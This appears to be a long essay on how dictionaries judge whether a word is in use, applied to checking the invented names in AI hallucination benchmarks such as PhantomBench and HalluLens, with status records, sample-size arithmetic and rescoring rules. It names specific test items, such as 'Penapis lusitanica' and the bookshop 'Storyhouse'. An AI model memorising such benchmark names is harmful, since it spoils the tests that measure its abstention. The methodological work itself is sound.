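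G² = 2 × [a ln(a/E₁) + b ln(b/E₂)]

where a count of zero contributes nothing. Suppose the month's text has 10 million words and the reference corpus 200 million. A word that occurs 12 times in the new text and never in the old has an E₁ of 12 × 10/210, or 0.57, and scores about 73. A word that occurs just once in the new text scores about 6. That is still above 3.84, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, so a system that used this cut-off would flag every stray misspelling. The makers of such a system have to set a higher threshold, and an editor still has to look at what passes.

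Katherine Connor Martin, who was head of US dictionaries at Oxford, says in Longreads' *How Do Words Get Added to the Dictionary* (2017) that the OED keeps promising words in a large database of possible additions. Wiktionary's page on the Oxford English Dictionary quotes the OED as explaining that an editor takes on words with enough evidence, and the rest stay on a watch list.

The editor then searches for more evidence in places where the word is likely to appear. An OED editor interviewed in Spotlight's *Which words?* (2025) looked for "headcanon", a fan's personal belief about a fictional character, on Tumblr and fan fiction sites. She looked for "interdimensional" in early science fiction. In VICE's *Why the Oxford English Dictionary Declared 'YOLO' and 'Clickbait' to Be Words*, Jonathan Dent of the OED's new words team estimates that a first draft for one meaning takes up to a day.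 Other editors and specialists then spend six months to a year improving it.

At Merriam-Webster, the person who writes the definition decides whether there is enough evidence, and senior colleagues review the decision. There is no committee vote. If the evidence falls short, the citations stay on file and editors look at them again for the next edition, so a rejection means "not enough evidence so far".

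### Three sets of criteria

Merriam-Webster's editors want a word to be in frequent, widespread and meaningful use. "Frequent" means that people keep using the word over time, so a short-lived word does not qualify. "Widespread" usually means that people use it across industries or regions. In Boing Boing's *How do new words get in the dictionary?* (2017), the lexicographer Kory Stamper gives the example of a word that appears in both *Vibe*, a music magazine, and *The Wall Street Journal*. "Meaningful" excludes words that people cite only as curiosities, such as a famous "longest word" that nobody uses with its supposed meaning.

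The OED requires "sufficiently sustained and widespread use", and its editors have given different figures for how long that use must last. Dent said in 2016 that most new words needed at least ten years of evidence, though five was sometimes enough. In 2025, the editor in *Spotlight* said five to ten years. Words that are already very common or important can go in sooner. Smithsonian Magazine's *Here's How the Oxford English Dictionary Chooses New Words* mentions livermorium, a chemical element named in 2012 and added in 2016. "Covid-19" was added within months.

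Other Oxford dictionaries have used shorter periods. In 2006, the teachers' magazine Tes quoted a rule of thumb from Oxford's website that a word could be added after five appearances in five printed sources over five years. Oxford Dictionaries' *How do you decide if new words should enter the dictionary?* says that the minimum for print used to be two or three years, but that new words can now reach a wide audience much faster.

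Wiktionary, which volunteers write, has the most explicit rule. Its May 2024 criteria for inclusion accept a word if it is in "clearly widespread use" or has at least three independent uses that convey its meaning, in "durably archived" media, over at least a year. An older version, quoted in FutureLearn's *Wiktionary inclusion criteria*, had "permanently recorded" instead of "durably archived". Editors change the policy by vote, so anyone who borrows the rule should note which version they used.

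| | Merriam-Webster | OED | Wiktionary, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Frequent, with no published number | No published number | Clearly widespread, or three uses |
| Range | Across industries or regions | A variety of independent sources | Independent uses, which can all come from one field |
| Time | Long enough to rule out a passing fashion | Usually five to ten years | One year, waived for very new words |
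| Who decides | The definer, with senior review | Editors | Volunteers, any of whom can challenge an entry |

The thresholds differ partly because the dictionaries have different purposes. Cormac McKeown, an editor at Collins, explains in World Wide Words' *Getting a word into dictionaries* that a smaller dictionary generally requires more hits in the corpus. An editor with limited space has to consider whether readers are likely to need the word. Wiktionary has no such limit, so its rule is closer to a test of whether anyone besides the inventor uses the word at all. Testers need to know the same thing about an invented name, so Wiktionary's rule is the most useful of the three for them.

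The number of uses Wiktionary requires also depends on how much people have written in a language. English words need three uses, but for many less documented living languages, one use, or even one mention in an approved source, is enough. This is sensible because failing to find a second example is weaker evidence against a word when there is less text to search.

### What each requirement keeps out

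The independence rule is meant to stop editors from counting copies as separate evidence. Wiktionary generally treats two uses as independent if they are different sentences by different people. A quotation and its original count as one use, as do two translations of the same sentence or two books by the same author. The other Oxford dictionaries similarly require evidence from more than one writer.

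A minimum time span keeps out words that are only briefly popular. In 2014, Kayla Newman coined "on fleek" (roughly, "perfect") in a short online video, and within months people were using it around the world. The OED still had no entry for it when Martin discussed it in 2017. Wiktionary describes its one-year minimum as "somewhat arbitrary" and waives it for "hot words", whose known durable sources are all less than two years old. Once a word passes that two-year limit, it needs uses at least a year apart, like any other word.

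Others can check evidence in lasting media years later, but nobody can confirm what a deleted post said, even though it was a use of the word. Wiktionary accepts books, magazines and durable recordings, as well as messages on the discussion network Usenet up to 21 February 2024. Other online sources can count if editors agree after a discussion of at least two weeks, and citations should link to an archived copy.

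Finally, the word has to convey a meaning. Wiktionary does not count word lists, remarks about a word's spelling, bare definitions or example sentences made up to illustrate a word. A sentence that explains a word can still count if it also uses the word, as when a boat race report says that the crew raised the jib and adds in brackets that a jib is a small sail.

This last distinction matters especially for invented entities. The *PhantomBench* list, the paper that quotes "levamisole dermatitis", and any blog post that discusses the paper all mention the phrase, but none of them shows that a doctor has used it for a patient's rash.

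### Nine citations for a made-up word

Suppose a tester invents "chainmurk" as a name for the black paste on a dirty bicycle chain and publishes it in a list in March 2024. An editor later collects the following citations, all made up for this example, and applies Wiktionary's rules to them.

| Date | Source | What it contains | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2024 | The tester's data file | The name in a list of 500 | No, it is a word list |
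| 10 June 2024 | Printed cycling magazine | "Wipe off the chainmurk before you oil the chain" | Yes |
| 2 July 2024 | Local newspaper | The magazine's sentence, quoted in full | No, it is a copy |
| 15 September 2024 | Repair manual by the writer of the magazine article | "Chainmurk shortens a chain's life" | No, it has the same author |
| 20 November 2024 | Social media post, since deleted | "Chainmurk all over my new jeans" | No, nobody can check it |
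| 12 January 2025 | Novel | "He had chainmurk to the elbows" | Yes |
| 8 April 2025 | Newspaper column on language | "'Chainmurk' has nine letters" | No, it only mentions the word |
| 30 May 2025 | Another printed cycling magazine | "Chainmurk, a paste of oil and grit, wears out the links" | Yes, it explains the word but also uses it |
| 4 September 2025 | Printed newspaper | "The thief left chainmurk on the door handle" | Yes |

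By the end of May 2025, the word has three independent uses, but the first and last are eleven days less than a year apart. Wiktionary could include it as a hot word until June 2026. The newspaper report in September extends the span to almost fifteen months, and the word then meets the ordinary rule. An OED editor would probably put it on the watch list and wait several more years.

The tester can't wait that long, because "What is chainmurk?" has a correct answer after the first magazine article, even though no dictionary would include the word on that evidence. The citations that dictionaries reject also matter, since a model can learn from a word list, a copied sentence or a post that its author later deleted.

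### Ghost words and planted entries

Dictionaries have sometimes included words that nobody used. Editors call such an entry a ghost word if it got in by mistake, and the best known is "dord". In July 1931, a chemistry consultant sent Merriam-Webster's predecessor a slip for "D or d", meaning that either letter could stand for "density". Slips for new entries had spaces between the letters, so somebody read this one as "Dord". An editor added a pronunciation, and the 1934 edition of *Webster's New International Dictionary* listed "dord" as a term in physics and chemistry.

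Merriam-Webster's *How a Ghost Word Appeared in the Dictionary* notes that the company's files contained no example of "dord" in use. Checking the entry against those files could have stopped it, but apparently nobody did. In 1939, an editor noticed that the word had no etymology, investigated, and asked for an urgent correction. Merriam-Webster dates the correction to 1947, although some copies without the word seem to have appeared from 1940. Other dictionaries continued to list it for years, according to *Esquivalence and Other Mountweazels* (2005).

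Other false entries are deliberate. The *New Oxford American Dictionary* of 2001 defined "esquivalience" as the wilful avoidance of one's official responsibilities, and suggested a French origin. Christine Lindberg, one of the editors, had invented the word as a trap for copyists, much like the map town of Agloe. The trap caught Dictionary.com, which carried the word and credited it to another dictionary from the same company, then removed it after *The New Yorker* exposed the trap in 2005.

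People have since started, or nearly started, to use the word. Wiktionary's entry for *esquivalience* gives three citations, from 2006, 2011 and 2014, but all are debatable, and a strict editor might accept none of them as ordinary use. The first is a *New Scientist* article about the planted entry, whose writer searched Google for the word and found the phrase "esquivalience in the Oval Office" only at result 112 of 51,800. The second is from a book that retells the dictionary's explanation of the trap and uses the word in passing. The third applies the word to the founder of the town in *The Simpsons*, and seems written to show the word off.

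As with bixonimania, counting search hits would have been misleading, because most of the top pages were presumably about the hoax. According to Boing Boing (2011), Lindberg also told the *Chicago Tribune* that she now used the word regularly, but an inventor's own use is weak evidence that others have adopted a word.

A fake entry can still be cited as real after it has been exposed. World Wide Words' *Nihilartikel* describes "zzxjoanw", supposedly a Maori drum, which appeared at the end of a music encyclopedia first published in 1903. Maori has no Z, X or J, and somebody exposed the entry as a fake in 1976, but at least two popular books on word origins cite it as real. Wiktionary's rule against counting an appearance in another dictionary as evidence of use would have kept out "zzxjoanw", "dord" and the copied "esquivalience".

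### Why a first date is provisional

Each entry in the OED includes dated quotations, with the earliest known one first. That quotation shows that the word is at least that old, but it seldom shows when somebody coined it.

Earlier examples keep turning up because more people are searching more text. The OED's editors have been revising the whole dictionary since 1993 and publish their progress every quarter, according to the New Statesman (2022). They can search large databases, whereas their predecessors had to rely on books, newspaper cuttings and handwritten slips. The editors also invite the public to send in earlier evidence, and Prospect's *Crowdsourcing the dictionary* describes a "contribute" button on every entry.

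The word "Nihilartikel", which some academics use for a planted entry, is a small-scale example of this. It looks German, but World Wide Words at first expressed doubt about whether it was a real German word or an English writer's joke. About half a dozen German examples from 2000 onwards suggested that it was real but rare. World Wide Words calls the oldest, from a Berlin newspaper of 16 July 2000, "the first so far found".

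Finding an earlier use of an invented name can change the explanation of what went wrong. If somebody found "chainmurk" in a cycling club's newsletter from 1952, the name would have been a collision from the start rather than a case of label drift, and the tester would have to reconsider every model's results, not just those of recent models.

### Scoring new words

Two published schemes try to measure how well a new word is doing. Allan Metcalf, a linguist and longtime officer of the American Dialect Society, described his in *Predicting New Words* (2002). It gives a word zero, one or two points for each of five factors, whose initials spell FUDGE. According to UXmatters' *UX Insights from the Success or Failure of Words* (2021), Metcalf took the idea from the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. The table shows his scores for "weapons-grade", in the sense of potent or spicy,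 and "AtmosFear", a futurist's term for nervousness about pollution and attacks on the environment.

| Factor | "weapons-grade" | "AtmosFear" |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | 2 | 1 |
| Unobtrusiveness (it doesn't look odd or too clever) | 2 | 0 |
| Diversity of users and situations | 2 | 0 |
| Generation of other forms and meanings | 1 | 0 |
| Endurance of the concept | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 2 |

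Metcalf expects words with seven or more points to succeed, those with five or six to remain in marginal use, and the rest to fail. He gives no points for filling a gap in the language, because English speakers put up with many gaps. They have many synonyms for "potent", for example, but have not adopted any of the new gender-neutral pronouns proposed.

In 2008, Chang and Ahrens tested the scale on 77 verbs that were new in Taiwan in 1996 and 1997 (*Towards a Model for the Prediction of Chinese Novel Verbs*). They scored the verbs with fixed rules and used a newspaper archive to see which were still in use in 2006. Using Metcalf's cut-off of seven would have meant predicting that nearly all the verbs would fail, so the researchers counted half marks as a prediction of survival.

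The scale correctly predicted the fate of 49 of the 77 verbs, or 64%. Predicting that every verb would survive would have been right 69% of the time, because 53 of them did. High scores were informative, since 29 of the 33 verbs that the scale predicted would survive did so. But more than half of the 44 that it predicted would fail also survived. Chang and Ahrens raised the accuracy to about 70% by dropping some factors and changing the weight of others, which is hardly better than predicting survival every time. Unobtrusiveness did not help predict which of these verbs would survive, perhaps because Chinese speakers readily adopt borrowed words.

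In *A Calculus for New Words* (2007), the lexicographer David Barnhart proposed a scheme that uses only things an editor can count: a word's forms, its frequency, its sources, its genres, and the length of time people have used it. "Chainmurk" has one form and four uses, in four sources and three genres, over almost fifteen months, if we include only the citations that passed.

Two editors with the same citations should get the same counts, but they could easily disagree about whether a word looks too clever. Barnhart's measures therefore seem more useful to testers, who need to describe the evidence for a name at a given date.

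### Where the practice stops

Dictionary editors check that people use a word, whether or not the thing it names exists. The 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* had an entry for an invented photographer, Lillian Virginia Mountweazel. Writers now call any fake entry planted in a reference work a mountweazel, and editors can collect citations for that word as they would for any other.

The word "bixonimania" could probably meet Wiktionary's standard, because Osmanovic Thunström, Banchhor and colleagues, and many journalists have written their own sentences about it over more than a year. But uses of a word can be independent even when all the information in them comes from one person, as it does here. A tester who borrows the dictionary rule therefore has to check separately whether the name refers to anything real.

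Wiktionary has a special rule for terms from fictional universes. It includes a term such as "lightsaber" in the main dictionary only if the term has three citations that do not depend on a reference to that universe. These citations show that people use the word outside the films, but not that lightsabers exist.

General dictionaries also leave out most names, which make up a large part of many tests. The OED does not cover proper names systematically, and Wiktionary's page on the OED lists "Amsterdam", "Red Cross" and "World War II" among the names without entries. Wiktionary does not define individual people under their full names, and it includes a company's name only if people also use it as an ordinary word or a family name.

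Wiktionary's rule for brand names is even stricter. It requires three independent citations spanning at least three years, from sources with no financial interest in the brand, and the cited text must not reveal what kind of product it is. The rule is meant to identify brands that have become part of the language, so an ordinary review of a new phone does not count, and a phone sold in every country could still have no entry.

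Dictionaries can also omit phrases with an obvious meaning. The Cambridge chapter explains that "dog days" needs an entry because it refers to hot weather, but "dog food" does not, because it means food for a dog. By the same reasoning, a general dictionary might leave out "levamisole dermatitis" even if doctors used the phrase every day.

Many other words are missing because editors have not found enough evidence or don't think their readers need them. Cook cites a 1978 estimate that English dictionaries recorded about 500 new words a year. A later survey found 1,000 new words in a single month's magazines, which would mean 12,000 a year, although some were probably not new that month. Merriam-Webster's editors say that words they leave out are "still real words", including those that only one profession, region or family uses.

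A dictionary can omit even the name of a common disease. Tes recounts that the first edition of the OED rejected "appendicitis" because doctors had only recently coined the word and the editors took it for medical jargon. In 1902, Edward VII developed appendicitis shortly before his coronation, which was postponed until he recovered, and newspapers were soon using the word widely.

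## A procedure for validating and maintaining invented entities

A tester who wrongly labels a disease non-existent will mark correct answers as errors until somebody finds the mistake. This does more harm than the omission of "appendicitis", which the dictionary's editors could add to a later edition. There seems to be no established standard for preventing such errors. The procedure proposed here combines dictionary rules with checks that test-makers already use, but nobody has yet tested the combination. Testers replace the "does not exist" label with a dated record, match the search to the kind of name, withdraw a name once they find one credible use of it, and repeat the checks as time passes and new models appear.

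### A record instead of a label

A yes-or-no label hides what somebody searched, and when. A record for each name should contain:

- the exact name, and the variants searched for, such as other spellings, word orders, plurals and translations
- the kind of thing it is supposed to be, and the sense in which it does not exist (no referent, no attestation, or no exposure for a particular model)
- the sources searched, with their versions and an estimate of their coverage
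- the date of the search, and who read the results
- every relevant hit, with its own date and a link to an archived copy
- a status

Five statuses cover most cases, and each leads to a different action.

| Status | What the search found | What to do with the name |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence found | Nothing about the name | Use it |
| Mentioned only | Lists, papers or posts about the name itself | Use it only for models trained before the first mention, with search off |
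| Used without a referent | People writing as if the thing existed, although it does not | Withdraw it for any model that could have read them |
| Known invention | A reliable account of how somebody made it up | Move it to a separate test with its own answer key |
| Real | Something that has the name | Withdraw it and correct earlier scores |

"Vegetative electron microscopy" has the third status, and the Octave of Florian has the fifth. A name moves from the first status to the second as soon as its makers publish it in a paper. If a checker can't decide what a hit means, the tester can suspend the name, much as the OED keeps a promising word on its watch list.

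Each record covers a name rather than a single question, because one name can appear in many questions. Dies and colleagues, for example, use affirmative and negated statements about invented cities. They put all statements containing the same name into the same part of the data, so that a name in the part used to train a model component never appears in another part. Likewise, if somebody finds a real medicine called Alumil, every statement about Alumil must be withdrawn.

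### Names with a registry

Official or near-complete lists exist for species, document identifiers, software packages and court cases. Testers should give these lists a lot of weight, because an entry in a good registry is strong evidence that the thing exists. Dictionary editors give them little weight because a bare entry doesn't show anybody using the word.

Finding no entry is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the registry's coverage, which can be hard to establish. Bang and colleagues write that ITIS, the species database they used for *HalluLens*, has more than 145,000 records, but ITIS's *Data Development History* counts more than 993,000 scientific names as of June 2026. Growth can hardly explain the difference, since the total on ITIS's home page rose by only 688 between 26 March and 4 May 2026. Bang and colleagues may have used part of the database or counted something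 else. A record of the database version and the number of names searched would settle the question.

The larger figure includes names at every rank, such as families and orders, and names that taxonomists no longer accept, so it doesn't mean that ITIS covers nearly half of all species. Testers should search the discarded names too, because a discarded name for a real beetle still refers to that beetle. About 87,000 of the names are unverified and come from an earlier list. According to an older ITIS page, the amount of review varies greatly by group, with relatively little for pseudoscorpions and more for bobtail squid.

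New names can also take time to reach a database. According to ITIS's *News*, a February 2026 update added 85 jawfish names. A tester who had happened to invent one of those names in January would have found no match in ITIS.

The Catalogue of Life, which combines expert checklists from around the world, is a better place to start. Plata and Bánki (2025), in *Catalogue of Life 2025*, report that it covers more than 2.2 million living species and gained 48,766 newly accepted names that year. Global Names' description of the catalogue, *Catalogue of Life* (updated October 2026), estimates that taxonomists recognise 2.3 million living species and that the catalogue probably includes just over 80% of known species. The 80% figure is inconsistent with the other two, since 2.2 million is about 96% of 2.3 million. It may be left over from an earlier edition, but a cautious tester would use it. Hobern,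 Barik and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a global list of accepted species VI* that no registry of species is complete.

The more species a registry covers, the fewer wrong labels get through. Suppose 1% of the names a program generates belong to real species. If the tester checks them against a registry that covers 40% of species, about 0.6% of the names that pass will be real. With 80% coverage, the figure falls to about 0.2%. These estimates assume the registry is equally likely to include any of the real names, so they are too low if the program often produces names from groups the registry covers poorly.

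Other registries have different gaps. Many older papers have no digital identifier. Software registries remove malicious packages, so a tester has to check whether a package has ever existed, not just whether it exists now. The electronic dockets of US federal courts do not cover state courts. A record should therefore name the registry and the part of the domain it covers, as in "no such case in the federal dockets", so that others can check the claim.

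### Names without a registry

Nobody keeps a complete public list of people, small firms, festivals or technical phrases, so testers have to combine several incomplete sources. A fixed corpus gives a result that others can repeat, a web search covers recent events, and specialist sources cover subjects that the other two tend to miss. For example, the Octave of Florian was in a database of medieval chants, and a strike at a small mine might be in a local newspaper archive.

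A program can find articles that contain both "levamisole" and "dermatitis", but a person then has to read them and decide whether any describes the condition in the question. That person should also search for the entity under other names, starting with an ordinary description of it.

Testers should fix the list of searches in advance and run the same ones for every name in a category. Otherwise they will probably search hardest for the names that look real and label the odd-looking ones on less evidence. They can also ask a specialist to review the patterns the program uses to generate names. Someone who knows the Christian calendar could say at once that "Octave of" followed by a saint's name is likely to produce real feasts. Removing that pattern would prevent more errors than checking the resulting names one by one.

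### Two worked records

The next table applies the procedure to two examples printed in *HalluLens*, an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* and a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse.

| | *Penapis lusitanica* | Storyhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No described animal species has this name | No bookshop in Hong Kong uses this name |
| Variants to search | *P. lusitanica*, *Penapis lusitanicus* | Story House, The Storyhouse, equivalent Chinese names |
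| Makers' check | Species database, 2024 version: no match | Web search, by April 2025: no match |
| Further evidence | A 2012 paper counts four species in the genus, none of them *lusitanica* | One web search on 6 December 2026: no exact match in the excerpts returned |
| Near matches | The genus *Penapis* is real | Ztoryhome in Hong Kong, Storyhouse in Chester |
| First known mention | *HalluLens* paper, April 2025 | *HalluLens* paper, April 2025 |
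| Main gap | Species described since 2012 | Shops with little online presence, Chinese names |
| Status, December 2026 | Mentioned only | Mentioned only |
| Decision | Keep for models trained before April 2025 | Replace |

*Penapis* is a genus of South American bees. *Penapis larraini Packer, a new species of rophitine bee* (Packer, 2012) describes its fourth species, from a fog oasis in the Chilean desert. Checking one registry may not be enough to find this species. A Spanish-language web page, *Perfil taxonómico*, which appears to reproduce ITIS data from the early 2000s, lists only the three older species. ITIS may have added the fourth since, but a tester who relied on that copy would have labelled a real bee non-existent. Moure's (2022) specialist bee catalogue includes it, in *Penapis larraini Packer, 2012*. Before using *Penapis lusitanica* again, a tester should read that catalogue's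 full list for the genus and look for later papers.

Because the genus is real, a well-informed model could reply that *Penapis* is a genus of bees but that it has no information about a species called *lusitanica*. This is an excellent answer, but a strict grader might fail it for containing facts, since Bang and colleagues give "providing any information" about an invented thing as an example of failure. To prevent this, the record can list true statements that a reply may include. It should also note that *lusitanica* means "from Portugal", an odd description for a South American bee, because a model may reject the name for that mismatch rather than for lack of information about the species.

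The evidence that Storyhouse does not exist is weaker. A company register gives legal names, which often differ from the names shops trade under, and a small shop may have only a Chinese name or a social media page. South China Morning Post's *Cafe, bookstore, gallery* describes Ztoryhome, a café in the Sai Ying Pun district where customers can read, buy food and see art. The names differ, so the "does not exist" label may still be correct. But somebody who asks a chatbot about a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse may well have misheard "Ztoryhome", and the most helpful reply would suggest that café. Replacing the name Storyhouse is easier than deciding how to grade every reply that does so.

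*HalluLens*, published in April 2025, identifies both names as invented, so a model trained on the paper can reject them from memory. Published cutoff dates can be wrong by several months, so it is safest to use these names only for models whose stated cutoff is well before April 2025.

### One credible use is enough

A tester should withdraw an invented name after finding one use of it, although Wiktionary normally requires three independent uses over at least a year before it includes an English word. Dictionaries need a stricter standard because a word that nobody uses may stay in print for years, as "dord" did. Withdrawing a name unnecessarily does little harm, since a program can generate another in seconds. Keeping a name that refers to something real is much worse, because every model that answers correctly loses a point.

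Let p be the chance that the name is real, W the cost of keeping a wrong label, and R the cost of replacing a good name. Withdrawing the name is the better choice when

p × W > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (R + W)

If a wrong label is 50 times as bad as having to replace a name, the tester should withdraw any name with more than about a 2% chance of being real. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, but a single page by someone who seems familiar with the entity will usually put the chance above 2%.

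Wiktionary's criteria for inclusion offer a precedent, since they also vary with how much harm a mistake could do. If a term insults a person, a group or a place, editors have two weeks to show that it meets the usual requirements. If they don't, anyone may have it deleted quickly, although editors can restore it if better evidence turns up. Testers could also adapt Wiktionary's rule for less documented languages by keeping a list of approved registries in which one entry is enough to show that an entity exists.

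For other sources, a use is credible only if it has a date and a source that others can check, applies the name to the kind of thing in the question, and does not come from the test or its makers. Typing errors don't count, nor do two neighbouring keywords that happen to form the name. The dictionary requirements for independence, variety and a minimum time span don't apply here, because something that one person has described only once can still exist, and a model can learn about it.

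If a language model made up a description of Storyhouse and somebody posted it online, the page would be poor evidence that the shop exists. But later models could learn from it, so testers would still have to remove the name from the test and record its status as "used without a referent".

Bixonimania, the fake eye disease, shows how a record changes and why an invented entity should be used only once. A careful checker could have recorded the following on three dates.

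| Date | Evidence | Status | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | None | No evidence found | Use |
| 1 April 2024 | Two blog posts, no medical source | Used without a referent (provisional) | Withdraw for new models and models with search |
| 1 December 2024 | The posts, two preprints with admissions in the text, one journal article | Known invention | Write an answer key for a separate test |

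On 1 April, the checker could not have been certain that the disease was fake, because a real, newly described condition might also appear first on a blog. Under the rule of one credible use, the checker can decide without resolving this uncertainty. Whether or not the disease was real, text about it was now available to models, so its name was no longer a clean test of abstention.

By December, a checker who counted sources would probably have chosen "real", because the name had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The procedure requires somebody to read the hits because a checker who followed the article's citation and read the preprint would have found the admission. The status hasn't changed since, but the record would now also include the news reports and the retraction, which are much better evidence than a joke in a preprint. The name is still usable for a model whose training ended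 before March 2024, provided that the model has no search tool.

### How many names to check

A large test may contain far more names than people can check thoroughly. Testers can instead check a random sample and use it to put an upper limit on the share of wrong labels. Suppose they want to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. If exactly 1% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of n names would be 0.99ⁿ. The sample has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

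n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

So the testers need to check 299 names and find no errors. If they find one or two, a larger sample can still support the same conclusion.

| Wrong labels found | Names to check for a 1% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

They have to choose the row before they start, because checking more names whenever an error turns up and stopping when the numbers look good would make the limit too optimistic. The smallest sample is also the most likely to reject a set with few wrong labels. If 0.2% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 299 will contain at least one error, which is enough to fail the set, about 45% of the time. A plan to check 628 names and allow two errors would fail the same set 13% of the time.

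These figures assume that the checkers recognise every real name. If they recognise only 80%, showing that the true error rate is below 1% requires showing that the rate of detectable errors is below 0.8%, which takes a sample of 373 names with no errors found. Testers can estimate how many real names the checkers miss by secretly adding some rare real ones to the sample.

A low error limit for the whole test doesn't guarantee a low error rate in each category. All 340 holiday names in *PhantomBench* could be real, and they would still be only 0.5% of the list. A category that receives its own score therefore needs its own sample. Small categories need fewer checks, because each name checked is a larger share of the total. For the holidays, checking 179 names and finding no errors would be enough to show that at most three of the 340, or 0.9%, were wrong. Since 179 is more than half of the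 names, it might be simpler to check them all.

### Rechecking, retiring and rescoring

The limit applies on the day of the check. If all the labels start out correct and names come to refer to real things at a rate of λ per year, the share of wrong labels reaches 1% after about 0.01/λ years. At the 2.1% a year estimated earlier for software packages, this takes just under six months. Long, odd phrases with a rate of 0.1% a year would take ten years to reach 1%, while short product names with a rate of 20% would take 18 days. Such product names are better used once and then replaced.

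A new model is also a reason to recheck, even if the next scheduled check is months away. Its training corpus may contain pages that didn't exist at the last check, or older pages that earlier corpora left out. The tester can focus on pages published since the last search, but should repeat the full search for a random sample of names in case the first search missed something.

The models' replies can suggest which supposedly invented names are real. If several unrelated models give the same date for an invented festival, and nothing in the name suggests that date, a real festival with that name may appear in their training data. But if testers investigate only the names that models accept, they will find and remove real names mostly from the acceptances, which will lower the scores. To avoid this bias, they should check a random sample of the rejected names just as carefully.

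When a name fails a check, the tester should retire it but keep its record and all the replies to it. Other researchers can then see why the name was removed, and the tester can reinstate it if the evidence turns out to be wrong. The tester should replace the name with one from the same category that is about as plausible. Convincing names are more likely to become real, so without such replacements the test will gradually be left with mostly implausible names, such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis".

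Which earlier results need correcting depends on when the name became real. If it was real all along, the tester should remove it from every model's score. If it became real in 2026, only the scores of models that could have learned about it are affected, because a model whose training ended in 2024 was still making up its answer.

Suppose a model accepted 26 of 650 names, or 4.0%, and eight of the 650 later turn out to have been real all along. If the model accepted five of those eight, its corrected rate is 21 out of 642, or 3.3%. The published result should include the number of names left, the version of the list and the date of the latest check, so that nobody compares 3.3% on the new version with 4.0% on the old one.

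Corrections also have to reach copies of the data. Dies and colleagues took their invented names from an earlier dataset by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, so anyone who retires a name from the original needs to keep a public list of changes that users of the copies can check.

### Cost, exposure and fresh names

Checking names by hand is slow. If a person needs five minutes for each name, a sample of 299 takes about 25 hours, but all 62,411 names in *PhantomBench* would take 5,200 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Testers can reduce the work by searching for every name automatically and having people read only the hits and the random sample. They can also make the test smaller. Bean and colleagues note that a small set of well-chosen items can be a more valid measure than a large one. With 1,000 names and an acceptance rate of 15%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage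 points, which is precise enough for most comparisons. Jung and Gonen use subsets of about this size for much of their analysis.

Checking a name can also expose it, because each web search reveals the name to the company that runs the search engine, and some of those companies also develop language models. Testers can limit this exposure by first searching downloaded registries and corpora on their own computers, then searching the web only for the names they didn't find there. Mixing in real names and invented ones that they don't plan to use would make the web searches less revealing. These steps don't give complete protection, so a name that has been searched online many times is best treated as partly exposed.

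Publishing the records straight away would also reveal the names. As a compromise, testers could publish the full records for the random sample and then retire those names, so that outsiders could check the error rate without seeing the rest of the list. The testers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete list, a short code calculated from the file. When they release the list later, anyone could use the code to confirm that it hasn't changed.

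Generating new names for every run, as Bang and colleagues do, makes most of the rechecking unnecessary, and this is the strongest argument against all this work. Jung and Gonen likewise expect their program to keep *PhantomBench* usable over time. However, each new batch will contain about as many collisions with real names as the last.

Testers who generate fresh names can therefore check the generator instead of the list. If they find no errors in a random sample of 299 names from its output, they can expect fewer than 1% wrong labels in later batches, as long as the source words and filters stay the same. The registries behind the filters must also be up to date. A generator that used a 2024 species list in 2027 would miss three years of new species, at tens of thousands a year. Testers should also save each batch and the models' replies so that they can correct a score if a name turns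 out to be real.

### Published guidance on valid tests

Much of this procedure applies general advice on test design to invented entities. Bean and colleagues give eight recommendations for building valid tests, with checklists. One recommended check is to verify the quality and relevance of all test items, especially in large or automatically generated sets. For invented entities, this implies recording the date of each check and planning to repeat it, because a claim that something does not exist may become false, while a correct answer to an arithmetic question stays correct.

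They also recommend measuring only the intended ability and controlling for others that could affect the result. Memory of the published list could affect a test of whether models notice gaps in their knowledge, so "mentioned only" is a separate status in the procedure. For tests that reuse older data, they ask for a description of the original's weaknesses and any changes, which would be much easier to write with a status record.

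Putting statistical limits on label errors would go beyond common practice. Of the 445 tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

Bang and colleagues set out four criteria for a hallucination test: protection against leaks, relevance to real use, stable results that still separate models, and reproducibility. Accurate labels would be a sensible fifth criterion. They checked a subset of the answer key for their short questions about Wikipedia and found that 97.2% of the automatically generated answers were correct. The same error rate of 2.8% in the labels on invented names would exceed the acceptance rate of Llama 3.1 405B on businesses, events and products.
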